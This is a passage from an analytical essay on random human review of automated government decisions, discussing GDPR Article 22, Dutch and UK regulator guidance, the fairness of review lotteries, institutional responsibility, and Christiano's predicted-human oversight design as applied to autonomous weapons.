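British figures show that an organisation's own account of its oversight may reveal little. The ICO cites a survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check automated outputs, while 2 percent reported no oversight. A firm that checked one output in a hundred could presumably have counted itself among the 84 percent. Only 1 percent of British businesses handling digital personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024. The ICO suggests that true use is low because many systems keep some human involvement, but it also notes that organisations often label their systems "decision support".

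### The status of the other 98 percent

If officials properly examine 2 percent of tax returns and software settles the rest, the tax office might want to say that its decisions are no longer solely automated.

The Dutch advice on tax assessments comes closest to answering this question. The tax office applies selection rules to every return, sending some to an official while the others lead straight to an assessment. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, Article 22 covers the assessments that nobody saw but not those that followed a proper manual check. Manually checking some returns doesn't take the other assessments outside Article 22, even though the same system sorted them all.

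The wording of the laws also supports this view. Article 22 protects a person from "a decision", and the British test concerns human involvement in "the taking of the decision". An official who reads one taxpayer's return takes no part in the decision about her neighbour's. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale list this kind of partial automation among five difficulties in applying Article 22, because software may decide alone for some people even if human input is adequate in general.

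Under older British guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a process is solely automated unless someone weighs the result before applying it to the individual, so it can still be solely automated if a human enters the data. The guidance also describes a solely automated process as one that excludes any human influence on the outcome. A tax office could argue that the law regulates processes, and that its own process isn't solely automated if officials use their random reviews to correct the rules, because they then influence every later assessment. But programmers influence every assessment too, so by this argument almost nothing would be solely automated.

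The process argument can also draw on the Dutch regulator's view that Article 22 forbids organisations from setting up certain processes, whether or not a particular person is harmed. But the regulator uses that view to extend protection to people whom an automated decision happened to favour, so it would be strange to use it to take protection away from 98 percent of taxpayers.

There is little case law, and neither SCHUFA nor the Dutch advice concerns a lottery. Still, the argument for judging each decision on its own seems much stronger. The table shows how it applies to three designs.

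| Design | Claims drawn | Claims not drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Ines decides the drawn claims before they take effect | Not solely automated, if her review is meaningful | Solely automated |
| Ines audits the drawn claims a month later | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| Christiano's loop acts on a prediction of the human's answer | Solely automated | Solely automated |

Christiano's design falls furthest short of its ambition, because no human takes part in any decision when it is made, even in the cases the draw selects. Even if the software predicts Ines accurately, the prediction is still the software's output. If the panel's later answer leads the agency to reopen a refusal, a person may take part in the new decision, but the first one remains automated.

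Selecting cases for human review at random is legally safer than selecting them by risk score. Dutch law exempts many automated decisions by public bodies from Article 22, but not those based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that software that marks 1 percent of applicants as risky has also profiled the other 99 percent. A random draw isn't profiling because it doesn't evaluate anyone. But if the software predicts fraud and therefore refuses a claim that wasn't drawn for review, that refusal is still based on profiling.

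### A safeguard that nobody can invoke

Random review can still help an agency comply. The Dutch advice draws on a passage in the GDPR's preamble that calls for suitable statistical procedures and for measures that correct inaccuracies and reduce the risk of error. A properly reviewed random sample fits that description well. But the same passage also calls for individual rights to obtain human intervention, give one's side and contest the decision, and random review doesn't secure these because a claimant can't demand to be selected.

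The UK ICO's March 2026 draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. An audit that Ines starts on her own initiative a month after a refusal is neither. The agency could therefore audit its decisions well and still break the law if claimants have no way to request human intervention.

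Some claims also need human review even if the lottery doesn't select them. Dutch authorities may skip hearing a person before many financial decisions, but only if a later appeal can fully undo the harm of a mistake. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes that the software must itself detect cases where an appeal might not do so. Its example is a surprising or large demand for money, due soon, that could force someone with little income or savings to do something they can't reverse. A 2 percent chance of review would not adequately protect a family that had to sell its car to pay.

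An agency can avoid many arguments about which claims had enough human involvement by offering every claimant the same rights. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), the British draft similarly recommends that an organisation apply the safeguards to all its decisions if it can't reliably separate significant ones from minor ones. Under this approach, the 10,000 claimants whose files Ines studied would keep their right to ask for another review, which seems reasonable because Ines also makes mistakes.

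### Appeals and lotteries reach different people

A right to ask for a human most helps people who know about it and can argue their case, as Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Appeals favour people with resources, so a right that seems equal can widen the gap between people with and without an adviser.

Suppose the imaginary agency refuses 200,000 claims a year, 10,000 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly refused claimants have someone to advise them, and 30 percent of that half appeal. Only 3 percent of the other half do. If four in five of these appeals succeed, 1,200 people with advice get their money, compared with 120 without it.

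A lottery treats the two groups equally. With p at 1 percent and a detection rate of 80 percent, it helps about 40 people in each. But appeals help three times as many, even in the group that uses them less effectively, so an agency that abolished appeals for the sake of equality would harm that group.

If the agency instead draws its 10,000 cases only from refusals, each refusal has a 5 percent chance of review, and the lottery corrects wrongful refusals for about 200 people in each group. For people without advisers, that is more than appeals correct. The agency should have both appeals and the lottery, and it could get more from the same number of reviews by drawing only from refusals that nobody has appealed. Michigan re-examined unappealed fraud penalties and reversed most of them, which shows that unappealed decisions can contain many mistakes.

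Huq considers several grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, and finds that none supports such a right in general. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. He thinks this would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better than a right to a human decision.

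Random review would help anyone enforcing that right. If the agency claims that 95 percent of its refusals are correct for every group of claimants, a court needs a sample of refusals from every group to check that claim. Appeals can't provide one, because they overrepresent people with advisers. But Huq's right leaves a mistaken refusal standing whenever the system as a whole is good enough, so a claimant wrongly refused money for rent would still need an appeal.

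### Is an equal chance enough?

Lotteries are appealing when several people have equally good claims to something the agency can't give to all of them. An official who picks cases by hand may favour people who write well or who remind her of someone close to her. If outsiders can verify the draw, she can't favour anyone, and nobody gains by flattering or bribing her. The person who loses has at least had the same chance as everyone else.

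The philosopher John Broome defends lotteries in *Fairness* (1990). He thinks that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If a good can't be divided, an equal chance of it gives people with equal claims a kind of partial satisfaction.

But claims often differ in how much they need an officer's attention. One refusal may cause a household to lose its home, while another concerns €5 a month. Errors are also about six times as common among the agency's marked claims as among the unmarked ones. An even lottery gives all these claims the same chance of review. Giving claims that need more attention a higher chance answers most of this objection, as long as every claim keeps some chance and the most serious ones go to an officer automatically.

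A lottery would also improve on some of what agencies do now. *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024), by the Dutch government's lawyers, Pels Rijcken, describes how the tax office runs a second automated selection when the selection rules pick out more cases than staff can handle. This second selection takes account of the backlog and the available staff. If the cases near the cut-off are about equally risky, small differences in a score decide who faces a check. Drawing lots among them would be at least as fair, and the tax office could explain it in a sentence.

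A harder objection is that nobody considers the cases of claimants who lose the draw, even if each had a 1 percent chance of human review. If a claimant is owed only an accurate decision, the draw may still have helped her, because the reviews also improve the software. But if she is owed a hearing, giving her a chance of one doesn't meet that obligation.

The comparison with scarce goods also favours the agency a little too much, because a government can hire more officers, while a hospital can't simply obtain more donor kidneys. Reviewing all 200,000 refusals at half an hour each would take 100,000 hours, or the work of about sixty people. The money may be better spent elsewhere, but a government that chooses to employ only three officers has created the scarcity itself, and it owes claimants a defence of that choice as well as the lottery.

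### Checks that burden and checks that help

Unlike the reviews discussed so far, which a claimant would want, many random reviews are fraud checks that most people would rather avoid. Nobody has a claim to be investigated. Instead, the agency has to justify the burden of these checks and share it out fairly.

A small burden raises few objections. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens doesn't regard ordinary, foreseeable checks as a significant effect, even if they take the citizen some time and effort. Nor does it count a higher chance that somebody will discover errors in the citizen's favour. An unannounced home visit that happens only because software picked the address is different, as is a full check that the same person faces year after year.

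A lottery is less likely than a selection rule to pick the same people repeatedly. If the agency draws 1 percent of a million claimants independently each year, about 100 of them will be selected two years in a row. A selection rule can pick the same people every year because their circumstances stay the same. The Dutch criteria that Pels Rijcken lists include a post-office-box address, earlier corrections and many people registered at one address. Someone who shares a crowded house because she is poor could meet the last criterion every year without ever having made a mistake.

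Random selection also casts no suspicion on the claimant, provided that the agency tells her she was chosen at random. The Dutch regulator wants people to learn why the authorities selected them by the time they receive the final decision, though the law may limit the detail to protect fraud detection. Telling people that their claims were drawn at random gives fraudsters no useful information.

Reviewing a refusal is much easier to justify to the person selected, because she can only gain from the review as long as the agency promises not to use it against her. The people who weren't selected have grounds to complain. When it reviews refusals, the agency should give more weight to need, and use chance for the cases it can't rank or hasn't recognised as doubtful.

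An officer who phones an employer to check whether a refusal was too harsh may learn about a second job that the claimant never reported. Without clear rules for such discoveries, people who might benefit from review will fear it. The agency could limit what officers may do with this information, perhaps allowing them to correct the claim but to impose a penalty only if there is evidence of deliberate fraud.

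Random checks of granted claims can also seem unfair. If officers find that a claimant was overpaid by mistake, she has to return money that others in the same position keep because they weren't selected. She had no right to the money, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that a correct legal consequence which should apply to everyone in the same situation doesn't normally count as a significant effect. This answers her objection to repaying the money, but it wouldn't justify a heavy fine meant to deter everyone else, because she would be paying it for the others' benefit only because she was selected at random.

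The agency also has to look for both errors that benefit citizens and errors that harm them. The Dutch regulator warns authorities against automating only the checks that protect themselves. The software should also detect signs that a citizen has made a mistake to her own disadvantage. A random sample can do this only if the agency tells its officers to report underpayments and counts finding them as a success.

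### Who answers for a decision nobody reviewed?

The public body that issues a decision is legally responsible for it, whether or not a person was involved. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens stresses that a fully automated decision still needs proper reasons and must remain open to challenge. It also rejects a Dutch provision that let each authority devise its own safeguards, because safeguards are supposed to bind the authority. By the same reasoning, a review probability protects claimants very little if the agency can lower it whenever money is short.

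It is harder to say who inside the agency should be held responsible. Ines is plainly responsible for the claims she decides. With p at 1 percent, each of those claims also represents about 100 others. If she approves a faulty refusal without reading it, she wrongs one claimant directly and may leave a fault in place for many more. She is responsible for the quality of the evidence her reviews provide about those other claims, but not for the claims themselves in the way she would be if she had decided them.

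The managers who receive that evidence have fewer excuses. Before the sample, they could say that they had no idea how often the software was wrong. Afterwards they know that about 30,000 decisions a year are wrong and that officers have corrected 240 of them. They therefore know that there are other victims, even though they can't identify them.

What the agency owes the people affected by errors depends on the cause. If many of the errors share a cause, such as the double-counted wages, the agency can find and reopen the affected claims. If the errors are scattered, it can't find them this way, and somebody senior has to decide openly whether the error rate is tolerable and set aside money for people who come forward later. These obligations give managers a reason to avoid measuring errors, so a legislature should treat a failure to measure them as a fault in itself.

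Wagner's concern about liability applies here too. If the agency named Ruth as the decision-maker on every refusal letter, outsiders could blame her for errors she had no time to find. Random review at least makes it hard for the agency to pretend that she decided the cases that weren't selected, because its records show that no officer opened them.

### A predicted human in charge of a weapon

Christiano applied his design to autonomous weapons, a much harder case. He argued that it would adequately answer the most common human-rights objections to them, as long as the system had passed his test of predicting careful human judgement better than a hurried person does. He thought some systems might already pass this test in simple settings.

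The argument is quite strong for one of the critics' concerns, that weapons will fail to distinguish civilians from fighters or will cause excessive civilian harm. Soldiers also make these mistakes, especially when they are frightened and have seconds to decide. If a hurried operator would wrongly approve one strike in 200 and the predictor one in 1,000, replacing the operator would spare civilians, and a rule requiring an operator would need a justification other than civilian safety.

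The test would be very difficult to pass honestly. Recorded cases come from past fighting, and an enemy who learns what the system predicts can change his behaviour to exploit it. Copies of one predictor would also share its mistakes, whereas a hundred operators, even tired ones, would make different mistakes. At Christiano's example rate of one consultation per 100,000 cases, a force that made 10,000 targeting decisions would have about a 90 percent chance of never consulting a human. Commanders could choose a higher rate, but an answer that arrived a month later would be too late to stop a strike.

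Many governments and campaigners demand "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but the phrase has no agreed legal definition. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a philosophical definition with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of the situation. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

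Christiano's design is meant to meet the first condition, and a predictor that passed a demanding test might largely do so. The design alone doesn't help meet the second, because the panel never considered the strike and it would be unfair to hold its members responsible for an answer they didn't give. A commander could meet the second condition through her own control over the system if she knew its error rate, limited where and for how long it could fire, and accepted responsibility for what it did there.

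Some critics believe that a person should weigh each decision to kill, because nobody should die as the output of a process that no one attended to. A prediction can't meet that demand, however accurate it is. Human Rights Watch treats weakly supervised weapons as fully autonomous, and would presumably treat counterfactually supervised ones the same way. Christiano's claim therefore seems too broad. If the design worked, it could address the worry about unlawful strikes, but the worries about accountability and dignity, which are also common, would remain.

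Christiano himself feared that autonomous weapons may make killing much cheaper and less risky for those who do it, and that the debate over human rights was obscuring this more serious problem. Perfectly predicting human judgement about each strike would not help with that. A government could start more wars because its own soldiers stayed at home, and the predicted human, asked about only one target at a time, might approve every strike.
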